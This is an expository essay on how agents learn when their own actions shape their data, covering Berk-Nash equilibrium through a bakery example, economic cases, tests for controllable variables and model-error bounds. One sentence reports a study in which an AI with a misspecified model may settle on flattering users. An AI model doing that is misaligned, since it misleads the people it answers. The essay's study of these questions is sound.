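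Treating the agent's action as a free choice is less safe when the environment contains predictors or copies of the agent. One way to keep an agent uncertain about its own acts, and to teach it their consequences, is to make it act at random now and then. Demski and Garrabrant object that a random act may not have the same consequences as a habitual one. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the employer is a good judge of character. The employer may never foresee a single random theft, but would not hire a person who steals as a matter of policy.

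The bakery's owner could be misled in the same way. If the owner usually orders 1 and customers guess the order from that habit, ordering 3 on a few random days loses an average of 3 each time. These trials correctly measure the effect of a surprise order, but the owner would have to keep ordering 3 until customers expected it to discover that a policy of ordering 3 earns 5.

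## When a response is mistaken for noise

In the responsive bakery, the chance of high demand is 80% after a day when everyone was served and 40% after any other day. An owner who wrongly believes that orders have no effect on demand may not discover the mistake, even with years of records of how many customers came each day. Suppose this owner thinks that demand is independent from day to day, estimates a single chance of high demand from the records, and orders 3 if the estimate is above 70%.

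| Order every day | Days with high demand | Order that looks best | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 57% | 1 | 3 |

Each record confirms the policy that produced it, which is why both orders are performatively stable.

Escaping would cost the owner little. After a day with customers turned away, a trial order of 3 earns −3 on average instead of 3. But that order serves every customer, so if the owner keeps ordering 3, profits rise from 3 a day to 5, and the extra 2 a day makes up the lost 6 in three days. The owner's model leaves out this benefit, so the trial looks like a bet at poor odds.

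### Exogenous and endogenous data

Data are exogenous if the agent's actions don't affect their statistics, and endogenous if they do. Demand records are exogenous in the fixed bakery and endogenous in the responsive one. Data can also be endogenous when the thing they describe is exogenous, as when a gambler chooses which slot machines to try.

The owner's model is misspecified, meaning that the truth is not among its hypotheses. It allows any fixed chance of high demand, but not one that depends on yesterday's service. The statistician R. H. Berk showed in 1966 that when someone with such a model learns from exogenous data by Bayes' rule, their belief concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, unless two or more are equally close. For example, someone who is certain that a fair coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time will never settle on one of the two.

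With endogenous data, the closest hypothesis depends on the agent's actions, which depend on the hypothesis it believes, so we have to solve for the hypothesis and the actions together. The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2016) named the solution after Berk and the game theorist John Nash in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. They extended the idea to problems with a changing state in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016).

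### Berk-Nash equilibrium

An agent starts with a set of hypotheses θ, each of which gives transition probabilities P_θ(s′ | s, a). The true probabilities are P(s′ | s, a). A Berk-Nash equilibrium consists of a policy, a belief about θ, and a long-run frequency m(s, a) for each pair of state and action, such that:

1. The policy is optimal if the belief is correct.
2. The belief gives weight only to the hypotheses that fit best, given the frequencies m.
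3. The frequencies m are those that the policy produces in the real environment.

The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares true and hypothetical probabilities. For one pair of state and action, it is

KL(s, a; θ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ln[ P(s′ | s, a) / P_θ(s′ | s, a) ]

This is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right for that pair and positive otherwise. The total misfit of a hypothesis is the average over all pairs, weighted by how often each occurs:

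misfit(θ) = Σ m(s, a) · KL(s, a; θ)

The weights come from the agent's own policy because the agent gets data only from situations it meets. In the bakery, an owner who always orders 3 never sees what happens after someone is turned away, so that situation has a weight of zero. An owner who always orders 1 turns someone away on 4 days out of 7. This changes which of two hypotheses has the smaller misfit:

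| Order every day | Misfit of "80%" | Misfit of "57%" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.218 | 0.084 |

Bayes' rule explains why this is the right measure. Each day's demand multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. After t days, the odds have typically moved by a factor of about e^(t × difference in misfit). An owner who starts with even odds and orders 3 for 100 days will favour "80%" by about 100,000 to 1. If the owner had ordered 1 instead, the odds would be more than 600,000 to 1 in favour of "57%". More data makes the owner more confident in both cases, but only ordering 3 leads to the right figure for the order that earns most.

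#### Why a few trials don't help

The gambler who gave up on the better machine too early would discover the mistake by trying it again now and then. But an owner with a misspecified model can experiment forever and still be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo see this as the main difference between their theory and earlier work on insufficient experimentation.

If the owner orders 3 on a random tenth of days and 1 on the rest, demand is high on 59% of days, up from 57%. High demand is no more common on the days the owner orders 3, because a larger order brings in more customers only on the following day, so the owner sees no reason to order 3. The share of high-demand days would pass 70% only if the owner ordered 3 on more than 64% of days.

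### Blaming yesterday's demand

In one of the bakery's two steady states, the owner always orders 3 and the owner's model fits the records perfectly. In the other, the owner always orders 1 and a misfit of 0.084 remains, because demand is not independent from day to day. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only the best available fit, however poor, while self-confirming equilibrium, an older and stricter concept, requires beliefs to be consistent with what the agent observes.

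An attentive owner could notice that the model doesn't fit the data. When the order is always 1, high demand follows a high day only 40% of the time but follows a low day 80% of the time. The owner might conclude that customers stock up on busy days and stay home the next day. In this new model, demand depends on yesterday's demand but still not on orders, and the best policy is to order 3 after a low day and 1 after a high day.

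The new policy changes the records again. No one goes without bread on a low day, so high demand still follows a low day 80% of the time. After a high day, the chance of high demand is 80% if the bakery had ordered 3 and 40% if it had ordered 1. Both kinds of high day now occur, and on average high demand follows a high day 57% of the time. That is still below 70%, so the owner sees no reason to change the policy.

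The bakery now earns 5 on the 35% of days that follow a low day and 3 on the others, or 3.70 on average. The better model adds 0.70 a day, but the bakery still earns 1.30 a day less than it would if the owner always ordered 3. The owner has found a real pattern in demand but misunderstood its cause.

Under this model, always ordering 1 is no longer a steady state, but always ordering 3 still is, because high demand then follows every kind of day 80% of the time.

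### A monopolist, a job seeker and an investor

The 2016 paper on MDPs works out three economic examples. Only the agent in the first example mistakes a response for noise. The agents in the other two overlook a correlation between variables they can't influence, but their choices determine how much this distorts what they learn.

The monopolist chooses a low or a high price each day and sells one unit or none, at no cost. A sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely, perhaps because customers talk. The monopolist thinks that the chance of a sale depends only on today's price. Take these made-up chances of a sale:

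| | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| After a sale | 80% | 70% |
| After no sale | 50% | 20% |

As we might expect, the monopolist can charge too much by ignoring the future sales that a high price loses. If the low price is 8 and the high price is 14, a monopolist who sometimes tries both ends up charging 14 and earns 5.6 a day. Dropping to 8 after each day without a sale would earn 7.6.

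But Esponda and Pouzo show that the price can also be too low. Suppose the high price is only 10. The monopolist settles on 8 and earns 5.71. On random trials, the price of 10 leads to a sale 56% of the time and earns 5.57 on average, so it looks slightly worse. But that average combines trials after a sale, when 10 is the better price, with trials after no sale, when 8 is better. Charging 10 after a sale and 8 after no sale would earn 5.88.

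With a high price of 12, neither price can last. Always charging 8 makes sales frequent, so 12 looks better, while always charging 12 makes sales rare, so 8 looks better. In the only steady state that survives occasional trials, the monopolist is indifferent between the two prices and charges 12 on about 89% of days. In the bakery, by contrast, placing any given order makes that order look like the right one.

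The job seeker receives wage offers from time to time and must decide which to accept. The seeker knows how wages vary but has to learn how often offers come, and assumes the chance of an offer is the same every month. In reality, firms fire more people and make fewer offers when the economy is weak.

Suppose good and bad months are equally likely. In good months, 2% of workers lose their jobs and 60% of the unemployed get an offer. In bad months, the figures are 10% and 20%. The average chance of an offer is 40%, but for someone who has just been fired it is only 27%, because most firings happen in bad months. A job seeker learns about offers only while out of work, including right after being fired. The seeker's estimate of the average chance therefore ends up between 27% and 40%, and the seeker accepts wages that are too low.

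This gets worse as the seeker accepts more offers, because they spend fewer months out of work by choice and a larger share of their evidence comes from firings. It also gets worse because the seeker doesn't realise that people tend to lose their jobs when new ones are scarce, and so overrates the safety of taking a job.

An investor divides wealth between consumption and investment each year. Investment is unusually productive in the same years that consumption is unusually valuable, but the investor thinks the two are unrelated. The investor consumes more in those years, so large investments fall in years of low productivity and their returns look poor. The investor concludes that investing more brings in little extra, and invests too little.

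For example, suppose a 1% larger investment raises next year's wealth by 0.5%, and consumption is worth twice as much in half of all years. With plausible values for the rest of the model, an investor who knew the true effect would invest 55% of wealth in ordinary years and 38% in years when consumption is worth double. The misinformed investor estimates the effect at 0.44% and invests 49% and 33%. If productivity were low when consumption is valuable, the misinformed investor would overestimate the effect and invest too much.

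#### Mistaking noise for a response

People can also make the opposite mistake and take noise for a response. In another example from Esponda and Pouzo, an instructor sees a student perform and either praises or criticises the student, who then performs again. The two performances are independent, so the instructor's comments have no effect. But a poor performance is usually followed by a better one and a good performance by a worse one, because most performances are closer to average. An instructor who doesn't know this concludes that criticism works and praise does harm.

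The instructor also loses reputation by calling a good performance bad. Suppose this loss is 2 for every standard deviation by which the performance was above average. The instructor then ends up praising only the best 19% of performances instead of the better half. If the loss is small enough, the instructor criticises everyone.

### Where learning ends up

The published version of the MDP paper, *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021), asks whether a Bayesian learner really ends up in such an equilibrium. Suppose the frequencies of states and actions settle down, and all the best-fitting hypotheses agree about the situations that keep occurring. The result is then a Berk-Nash equilibrium if at least one of these conditions also holds:

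- The agent believes that the present state has no effect on the next state or on rewards.
- The best-fitting hypotheses agree about every situation, including those that never occur.
- Every state keeps occurring, and the agent's policy settles down too.

The owner who thinks that demand is independent from day to day meets the first condition. The theorem limits where behaviour can settle but does not guarantee that it will.

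When there are several equilibria, learning may not lead to all of them. The bakery has a third equilibrium besides always ordering 3 and always ordering 1. If the owner orders 1 on a random 36% of days, demand is high on exactly 70% of days, and the owner is indifferent between the two orders. But a few busy days in a row would raise the owner's estimate of how often demand is high above 70%. The owner would then order 3 every day, which would bring in more customers and raise the estimate further. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) finds that in its model, beliefs converge to unstable equilibria of this kind with probability zero.

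The starting belief and luck determine which of the other two equilibria the owner reaches. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies this for Thompson sampling, a common method in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. When there are two self-confirming outcomes, the agent ends up in one of them, and the probability of each can be calculated. Two bakeries with the same customers and the same method could therefore end up with different orders, and neither owner would see a reason to change.

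*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the theory to an AI that can answer honestly or tell users what they want to hear. If its model of the environment is misspecified, the AI may settle only on honesty, settle only on flattery, be able to settle on either, or switch between them forever. With a correct model, there is exactly one steady state, apart from ties.

### When experimenting has a negative value

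The conditions for reaching a Berk-Nash equilibrium are needed because the definition treats the agent's belief as fixed. A real learner knows that its belief will change, and knowing this can make an action look worse than it would under a fixed belief.

In an example adapted from Esponda and Pouzo, a coin lies under a cup, and the agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely. The agent can bet on either side and win 1 if right, or take a safe payment of 2/3. The agent can also pay 1/3 to meet a dealer tomorrow, who will offer a choice between 2/3 and a ticket that pays 3 if the coin shows the side the dealer names. The dealer has seen the coin and always names the wrong side.

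Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that plans with a fixed belief of 50% thinks the ticket will be worth 1.5, so it values the meeting at −1/3 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.02, which is more than the safe payment. An agent that expects to learn realises that the dealer's offer will reveal the coin. It will turn down the ticket and take 2/3, so it values the meeting at only −1/3 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.27 and takes the safe payment today.

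The value of experimentation is the expected future value when the belief changes with the evidence, minus the value when the belief stays fixed. Here it is 2/3 − 1.5, or about −0.83. It is negative because the fixed-belief calculation wrongly assumed that the ticket would still have an even chance of winning once the dealer had offered it, not because information harms the agent.

Experimenting can't have negative value for the gambler at the slot machines, who could always ignore the results and play as before, with the same expected winnings. The dealer's offer is different because it both changes the agent's options and gives information about them.

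The published version extends the example to a repeated problem. A patient learner may then choose the safe option forever, a steady state that is not a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The learner's model is correct, so misspecification is not the cause.

### Computing the steady states

Esponda and Pouzo proved that an equilibrium exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite, so their proof does not cover their own example of an investor, whose wealth can take any value. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2023) extends the proof to many such problems. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) derives an upper bound on the utility an agent loses by using a misspecified model.

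Finding an equilibrium is a separate problem, and *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) formulates it in two ways. The first writes the definition as a system of equations and inequalities, and any solution is an equilibrium. The second is a two-level optimisation problem. For each hypothesis, the lower level finds the policy that would be best if the hypothesis were true. The upper level then picks the hypothesis with the smallest misfit on the data that its policy would produce.

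A tiny change in belief can make the best policy jump from one action to another, which is hard for optimisation methods to handle. Zhu and Han therefore add a small reward for randomness, so that the policy changes smoothly with belief.

They state that a solution of the two-level problem is always an equilibrium, but this seems to be wrong. Suppose scarcity attracts customers, so that demand is high on 80% of days when the bakery orders 1 and on 60% of days when it orders 3, but the owner thinks the order makes no difference to demand. In equilibrium, the owner places each order half the time, sees high demand on 70% of days and is indifferent between the two orders. The misfit is 0.024. The solution of the two-level problem is instead to believe that demand is high on 70% of days and always order 3, which has a misfit of only 0.023. But that owner would see high demand on 60% of days,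 so the belief would not last.

The two-level problem evaluates each hypothesis on the data its own policy would produce, while an equilibrium evaluates them all on the same data. This is the difference between performative optimality and performative stability, with misfit as the loss.

Zhu and Han also let an agent choose among hypotheses while it acts. In a test with three states and two actions, the agent's four hypotheses were the true probabilities mixed with 5%, 15%, 30% or 45% noise. By the end of 1,500 rounds, it was choosing the most accurate one about 82% of the time. This was an easy case because the hypothesis with the least noise fits best whatever the agent does. An agent in the responsive bakery has a harder problem because its own orders determine which hypothesis fits best.

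### Do people overlook their own influence?

In the theory, an agent learns perfectly within a wrong model. Laboratory evidence on whether people hold such models comes mainly from the beer distribution game, in which players manage the stages of a supply chain. Each player orders stock from the next stage and waits for it to arrive. Players often forget about orders that are still on the way, so they order too much and then cut back, which causes large swings in orders and stocks. They tend to blame outside events for these swings, although their own decisions cause most of them. In a related experiment, practice improved people's results on average but gave them little insight into how the system worked.

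These players resemble the bakery owner, but a wrong belief about customers can't fully explain the swings in their orders. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed the usual operational causes and told all players the distribution of customer demand. Orders still varied more the further a stage was from the customer (the bullwhip effect). A player who knows how customers behave may still misjudge how the other players will respond or lose track of orders on the way. The experiments are good evidence that people neglect the effects of their own actions, but they don't show that people settle into a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which might take far more rounds than a game lasts.

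## Detecting a response, and when it is small enough to ignore

A bakery owner who always orders 1 cannot find out whether orders affect demand, even with perfect records. In the responsive bakery, this owner's records show high demand after 40% of high days and 80% of low days. Both the true model and a model in which demand depends only on the previous day's demand fit these records exactly. Their predictions differ only after a larger order on a high day, which the owner has never tried.

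These records are on-policy data, meaning they were recorded while the agent followed its current policy. More on-policy data would not help, so the owner has to vary the order. Suppose the owner tosses a coin each morning to choose between ordering 1 and 3, then looks only at the days that came after a day of high demand. If orders had no effect, high demand would be equally common after both order sizes. In fact, on these days, high demand follows 80% of the orders of 3 and 40% of the orders of 1. With about 23 such days for each order size, a standard test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

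The experiment is cheap. With random orders, demand is high on two days out of three, so it takes about 69 days to fill both groups. During that time the owner earns an average of 2.67 a day instead of 3, losing about 23 in total. Ordering 3 from then on earns an extra 2 a day, which pays for the experiment in 12 days.

### Searching for the exogenous part

Real problems can have dozens of variables, and nobody may know which ones respond. In 2018, Dietterich and colleagues proposed to search for the largest part z of the state that meets the condition

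I(z′ ; (e, a) | z) < threshold

Here e is the rest of the state and a is the action. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing e and a improves a prediction of the next z when the present z is already known. If it is zero, z is exogenous in the sense of an Exo-MDP.

The first algorithm starts with the whole state as its candidate for the exogenous part and shrinks it until it passes the test. The second algorithm is faster and builds up the exogenous part one component at a time. It searches for a component whose next value doesn't depend on the action, then checks that this value doesn't depend on the endogenous part, e, either, because the action could affect it indirectly through e.

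Both algorithms also consider weighted sums of the observed variables. Suppose one gauge shows a reservoir's level and another shows the level plus the inflow. Neither reading is exogenous, but their difference, the inflow, is.

Mutual information is hard to work with, so the algorithms use partial correlation, which detects only linear relationships. Dietterich and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05. For a single variable, this roughly means that a response counts as absent if e and a explain less than 5% of the variation that z leaves unexplained.

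This search would wrongly label demand exogenous from the records of the owner who always orders 1, even with unlimited data. The order never changes, and demand alone determines whether the bakery turned someone away, so neither improves the prediction. If the owner chose each order by coin toss, the order and yesterday's service would explain about 12% of the remaining variation, and the search would correctly label demand endogenous. But if the owner ordered 3 on only a random tenth of days, they would explain about 4%, and the search would again label demand exogenous. The result depends on how much the agent experiments as well as on how strongly the environment responds. Dietterich and colleagues called the best way to explore for this purpose an important open question.

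### Testing each variable with random actions

Records can also make an exogenous variable look controllable. Suppose an owner knows the festival calendar and orders 3 on festival days, when a nearby hotel raises its prices. The orders then correlate perfectly with the hotel's prices, although they have never changed them. The orders correlate much less with the next day's demand, so ranking variables by their correlation with the orders would put the hotel's price above demand.

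Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, prove that this kind of mistake can persist however well we estimate the correlations. To avoid it, they compare two sets of data. In one, the agent follows some ordinary policy for 80 runs of 200 steps. In the other, it acts at random for the same number of runs. They measure how much each variable typically moves over 1, 5 and 10 steps, and test whether this differs between the two sets. In the bakery, demand changes from one day to the next 69% of the time under a constant order of 1, but 53% under random orders. The hotel's prices change equally often under both policies.

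They tested the method on simulated robots after adding irrelevant variables to the robots' observations. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and 50 irrelevant variables hid the 6 real ones:

| Variables given to the learner | Average return |
|---|---|
| All 56 | 12 |
| The 6 that share most information with the actions in ordinary data | 12 |
| Those that pass the test with random actions | 929 |
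| The 6 real ones | 925 |

In 11 of 12 settings, using the test worked about as well as knowing the real variables. The test could also detect variables that were only about 5% under the robot's control.

These experiments favoured the method because the irrelevant variables could not respond to the robot's actions, directly or indirectly. The standard version can also miss an action that shifts a variable's average without changing how much it fluctuates, so Liu and colleagues suggest testing the averages too. The method also requires letting the agent act at random, which is easy in a simulator but may not be with a real robot.

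*From Pixels to Factors* (2025) uses a gentler comparison. It assumes the agent has an action that does nothing, so it can watch how the world changes by itself. This suits a robot that can stand still, but the bakery has no such action, because ordering nothing would send every customer away.

### When random actions are not enough

Some responses appear only in situations that an agent is unlikely to reach by chance. Suppose customers put up with a bread shortage for nine days in a row but go elsewhere after the tenth. If the owner chooses orders by coin toss, the chance of ten small orders in any given ten days is 1 in 1,024, and demand would also have to be high on all ten. To see this response, the owner would have to order 1 for ten days on purpose. As *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* explains, an agent therefore can't test which variables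 it controls before it explores, because it has to explore to find them. But it also needs to know some of them to explore efficiently.

A policy can also create misleading links between variables. If a dam operator released water whenever a red boat passed, the water level would depend on the boats. The agent should therefore base its actions only on variables it has already shown to be endogenous.

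ExoRL, the algorithm that Efroni and colleagues propose, follows this rule. It works forward through an episode, and at each step it finds a set of variables that it can show to be endogenous and a small collection of policies that reach all the situations those variables can describe. It looks for only enough endogenous variables to explore well.

The number of episodes the method needs grows polynomially with the number of endogenous states, but only logarithmically with the total number of variables. With 100 two-valued variables, of which 3 are endogenous, there are 8 endogenous states and about 10³⁰ states in total. The guarantee assumes that the agent can reach each endogenous state with at least some minimum probability, unless the state is unreachable. It also assumes a strict version of an Exo-MDP, in which the exogenous variables affect neither the reward nor the endogenous variables.

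### Does the action affect the next state at all?

Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, start with the coarser question of whether an agent's actions affect later states at all. Their example is a phone app that encourages people to walk. A message may annoy users so much that they ignore later ones, and then the app should plan ahead. But if users' responses depend only on things like the weather and their work schedule, the app can choose whatever works best now, and it will learn faster by doing so.

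The agent can compare the hypothesis that the probabilities of the next state are the same for all actions with the hypothesis that each action has its own. It updates its belief in each by Bayes' rule. Suppose the bakery's owner has recorded what happened after days of high demand. Demand was high again the next day on 18 of the 23 occasions when the owner ordered 3, and on 9 of the 23 when the owner ordered 1. If each unknown probability was initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this evidence favours the second hypothesis by about 12 to 1. An owner who started with even odds would now be 92% sure that orders matter, and one who started at 10% would be 58% sure.

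If the owner had always ordered 1, both hypotheses would have predicted the data equally well, and the owner's belief would never have changed. To get around this, the algorithm randomly picks a method at the start of each episode, either one that ignores effects on the next state or one that plans for them, using its current beliefs as the probabilities. An agent that gives such effects a 10% chance therefore still plans for them in a tenth of episodes, and may then try actions that it would otherwise avoid.

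In simulations, this approach did far better than ignoring the effects when they existed, and nearly as well when they didn't. Zhang and colleagues also let the user exempt variables that are known to be exogenous, such as the weather, which text messages can't change.

### Revising a causal model after a surprise

The methods so far use a list of possible responses written in advance. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent whose list may not include the true response. The agent plans with the causal models it considers possible. If it observes something that none of them could produce, it switches to other models.

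In the paper's main example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. The governor expects people to hunt the snakes, which would raise utility from −2 to −1. Instead, people breed snakes for the bounty, many escape, and utility falls to −5. The governor's model can't explain why there are more snakes, so the governor adopts a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

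In another example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun wouldn't rise without it. Skipping the ritual once would prove them wrong, but in their model that would be a disaster, so they never skip it.

These two examples have no randomness, so one observation can refute a model, but this is rarely true of noisy data. A bakery owner who thinks that demand is independent from day to day will never see a day that the model rules out, and so in this theory would never have to look for another model. Halpern and colleagues show that such an agent may never even settle on one action. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, but the agent is sure that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, and doesn't know which is which. Whichever action it takes succeeds only half the time, which makes the other look better, so it keeps switching between them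 forever.

The example also makes the governor's recovery too easy by assuming that the governor's next model is the true one. The theory doesn't explain how anyone would think of breeding.

They do offer a way to represent an agent that suspects it has missed something. The agent guesses the chance ξ that an action will lead to an unforeseen discovery, and the value v* that such a discovery would have:

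value of the action = ξ · v* + (1 − ξ) · (its value in the agent's current model)

Suppose the owner who always orders 1 thinks that demand is high on a fixed 57% of days. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing to order 1 is worth 30, and ordering 3 once before going back to 1 is worth 27.4. If the owner thinks a discovery would be worth 50, the trial is worthwhile when its chance of leading to one is above about 11%. This gives the agent a reason to try something that looks worse under its model. But it is hard to see how the agent could make a good estimate of the chance or the value of a discovery, since it hasn't thought of what it might discover.

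### Does changing the world make it harder to learn about?

An agent has to change something to detect a response, but the change can also make its data less representative. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a model trained on a sample of people who react to its predictions. The paper proves upper bounds on how much worse the model can do in the wider population than in the sample. The bounds rise with the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the predictions.

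They illustrate this with German employment records. A job centre might predict who will remain unemployed and send those people on training courses, which help them find work and so change the outcome. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days. The resulting bound, which holds with 95% probability, is about 0.3, of which 0.29 comes from the people whose data changed and 0.01 from the size of the sample. This is a large bound for logistic loss, since a forecaster who always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69.

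The illustration doesn't measure a real effect of predictions, because Rodemann and colleagues had no record of any predictions from the time. Nobody knows how many of the 1,816 changes a prediction would have caused. In a second calculation, they simulated sending between 1% and 50% of job seekers on courses that always led to a job, and the bound rose with the share who took part. They conclude that the more a model affects its data, the less one can learn from that data.

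This is too strong as a general statement. The bound covers a worst case in which people in the sample make the predictions come true and people elsewhere do the opposite. It also concerns only how well a model fitted to the changed sample describes other people. The changes can make it easier to learn how people respond, because the job centre can count how many reacted. Rodemann and colleagues use this count to estimate the response in the population. For example, if all the changes in the sample were reactions, about 3.0% of the sample reacted, and with 95% confidence the share in the population is at most 3.1%. They also show that repeated rounds of predictions can make this estimate more precise. The bakery owner's coin tosses likewise disturb demand, and without that disturbance the records would contain no evidence of a response.

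### How much can a neglected influence cost?

Many influences are too weak to detect. If turning someone away lowered the chance of high demand from 80% to 79%, the owner would need about 25,600 days in each group to detect the change, instead of 23. Detecting a fall of a tenth of a percentage point would take about 2.5 million days in each group. An agent therefore has to ignore some influences without knowing whether they exist, and it would help to know how much the agent can lose by ignoring them.

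Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them but has slightly wrong transition probabilities. Let ε be the largest error in total variation, which is the most that the true and modelled probabilities can differ for any event. For a fixed policy, let V be its true value and V̂ its value in the model. The rewards cancel when we subtract one Bellman equation from the other, and we can write the rest as two sums:

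V̂(s) − V(s) = γ · Σ [P̂(s′) − P(s′)] · V̂(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′) · [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

The first sum is the error made in this step. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and at most ε of probability is in the wrong place, so this sum is at most ε/(1 − γ). The second sum is the error carried over from later steps. If Δ is the largest gap between V̂ and V in any state, this sum is at most Δ. Therefore

Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

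This is a form of the "simulation lemma", which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to Kearns and Singh. That paper's version has a constant twice as large, but it averages the error over the situations the policy reaches in the model, so errors elsewhere don't count.

We still need to get from the error in valuing one policy to the loss from choosing the wrong one. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) does this by splitting the loss into three brackets. Here "best" is the policy that is really best, and "chosen" is the one that is best in the model:

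loss = [V(best) − V̂(best)] + [V̂(best) − V̂(chosen)] + [V̂(chosen) − V(chosen)]

The first and last brackets are at most Δ each. The middle one is zero or negative, because no policy does better in the model than the chosen one. So

loss ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)²

The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most a fraction 2γε/(1 − γ) of that value. When ε is 0.001, this bound is 1.8% for γ = 0.9 and 19.8% for γ = 0.99.

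#### Why patient agents have more to lose

A small error can add up over a long future. Suppose a shop can sell a safe product that earns 0.999 a day, or a risky one that earns 1 but has a 0.1% chance each day of closing the shop for good. An owner who leaves out this risk will sell the risky product. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the safe product is worth 99.9 and the risky one 91.0, so the owner loses 8.9% of the highest possible value. With γ at 0.9, the loss is only 0.8%.

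The bound is about twice as high as these losses because it also allows for a model that undervalues the best policy. According to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), the usual bound on a single policy's error is the best possible linear one when errors are tiny, but much too pessimistic for large errors and for γ close to 1. In the responsive bakery, for instance, a fixed 57% chance of high demand is wrong by up to 23 percentage points. If we rescale profits to lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the loss is more than 400% of the highest possible value, which is too high to be useful. The actual loss from always ordering 1 is 10%.

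#### When the loss is zero

The bound can be far too cautious even when ε is small. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the error in a policy's value as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path the agent takes. Each one-step error depends on how much probability the model misplaces and how much the states differ in value, so confusing two equally good states adds no error.

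In the bakery where turning someone away lowers the chance of high demand from 80% to 79%, ε is 0.01 and the bound at a γ of 0.9 is 18%. But a day that starts at 79% is worth just 0.2 less than one that starts at 80%. Ordering 1 has an 80% chance of leading to such a day, so the neglected effect is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.14. Ordering 3 earns 2 more than ordering 1 on the day itself, so an owner who ignores the effect still orders 3 and loses nothing.

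This suggests a more useful check than the bound. The agent can estimate the largest effect it might have missed and compare it with the margin by which its chosen action wins. If the margin is larger in every situation, accounting for the effect wouldn't change the choice. The estimate must be a plausible upper limit, which might come from an experiment too small to detect the effect.

### Selling shares without treating the price as fixed

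A small investor can usually take share prices as given, but a fund selling a large block of shares can't, because its sales push the price down. Maran and colleagues assumed no such effect in their share-selling experiment, but they cite a 2001 paper by Almgren and Chriss for a way to include it. The model's price process then stays exogenous, and the effect of the sales goes into the reward.

In a simple version, the seller receives for each share

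price received = p − k × (shares already sold) − c × (shares sold now)

Here p is the price there would have been without the seller. The term with k is a permanent effect, and the term with c is a temporary discount for selling many shares at once. The seller can calculate both from its own actions, so it only needs to forecast p, and P(p′ | p) contains no action.

For example, let p average 100 throughout, with k at 0.01 and c at 0.02, and suppose the seller has 100 shares:

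| Way of selling | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| All at once | 9,800 |
| Two sales of 50 | 9,875 |
| Ten sales of 10 | 9,935 |

A seller who took the price as given would expect 10,000 in each case and see no reason to spread the sales out. With one share to sell, the same mistake would cost 0.02. Selling a hundred times as many shares at once costs ten thousand times as much, because the discount is a hundred times larger and applies to a hundred times as many shares. A small investor can therefore ignore the effect, but a fund can't.

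The device works as long as the real price is the sum of a part that no sale affects and a part that the seller can calculate. Some complications are easy to include. For example, if the effect treated as permanent wears off after a few days, the model can include the remaining effect as another endogenous variable.

It fails when the sales change how p moves next. Other traders may notice a large seller and sell first, or a fall below some price may trigger automatic sales by other investors. P(p′ | p) is then wrong, and correcting today's revenue won't fix it. The transition probabilities have to include the other traders' reactions, which makes part of the price endogenous.

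The seller also needs to know k and c, and past trades may give misleading estimates of them. If a fund tends to sell when it expects prices to fall, its records will show prices falling after its sales even if the sales had no effect. Varying the size or timing of some sales at random would help, as it did in the bakery. If the fund replays old prices to test a new plan, it should first remove the effect of its own sales from those prices.

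### Many small influences

Suppose a thousand investors own one share each and use the same trading program. With k at 0.01, each sale lowers the price by 0.01, which no investor would notice. If the program makes them all sell on the same day, the price falls by 10. Similarly, the error bound for a single agent doesn't rule out a large combined effect. If each agent changes a probability by 0.001, a thousand agents who act alike could in principle change it by 1, the largest change possible.

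Each investor is still right to ignore the effect of their own sale, because the other 999 will sell anyway. But a forecast based on prices from before the program became popular will now be wrong. Whoever writes the program is choosing a thousand sales at once, so the price is endogenous with respect to the program's policy, even though it is practically exogenous with respect to one investor's sale.

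Route-planning apps have the same problem. Rodemann and colleagues discuss a company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. Suppose a side road normally takes 5 minutes longer than the main road does without a jam, and each car that takes the side road adds 0.6 seconds to the journey. If the app predicts a 10-minute delay on the main road, one driver saves about 5 minutes by switching. If a thousand drivers switch, they add 10 minutes to the side road, and all of them would have been better off staying on the main road.

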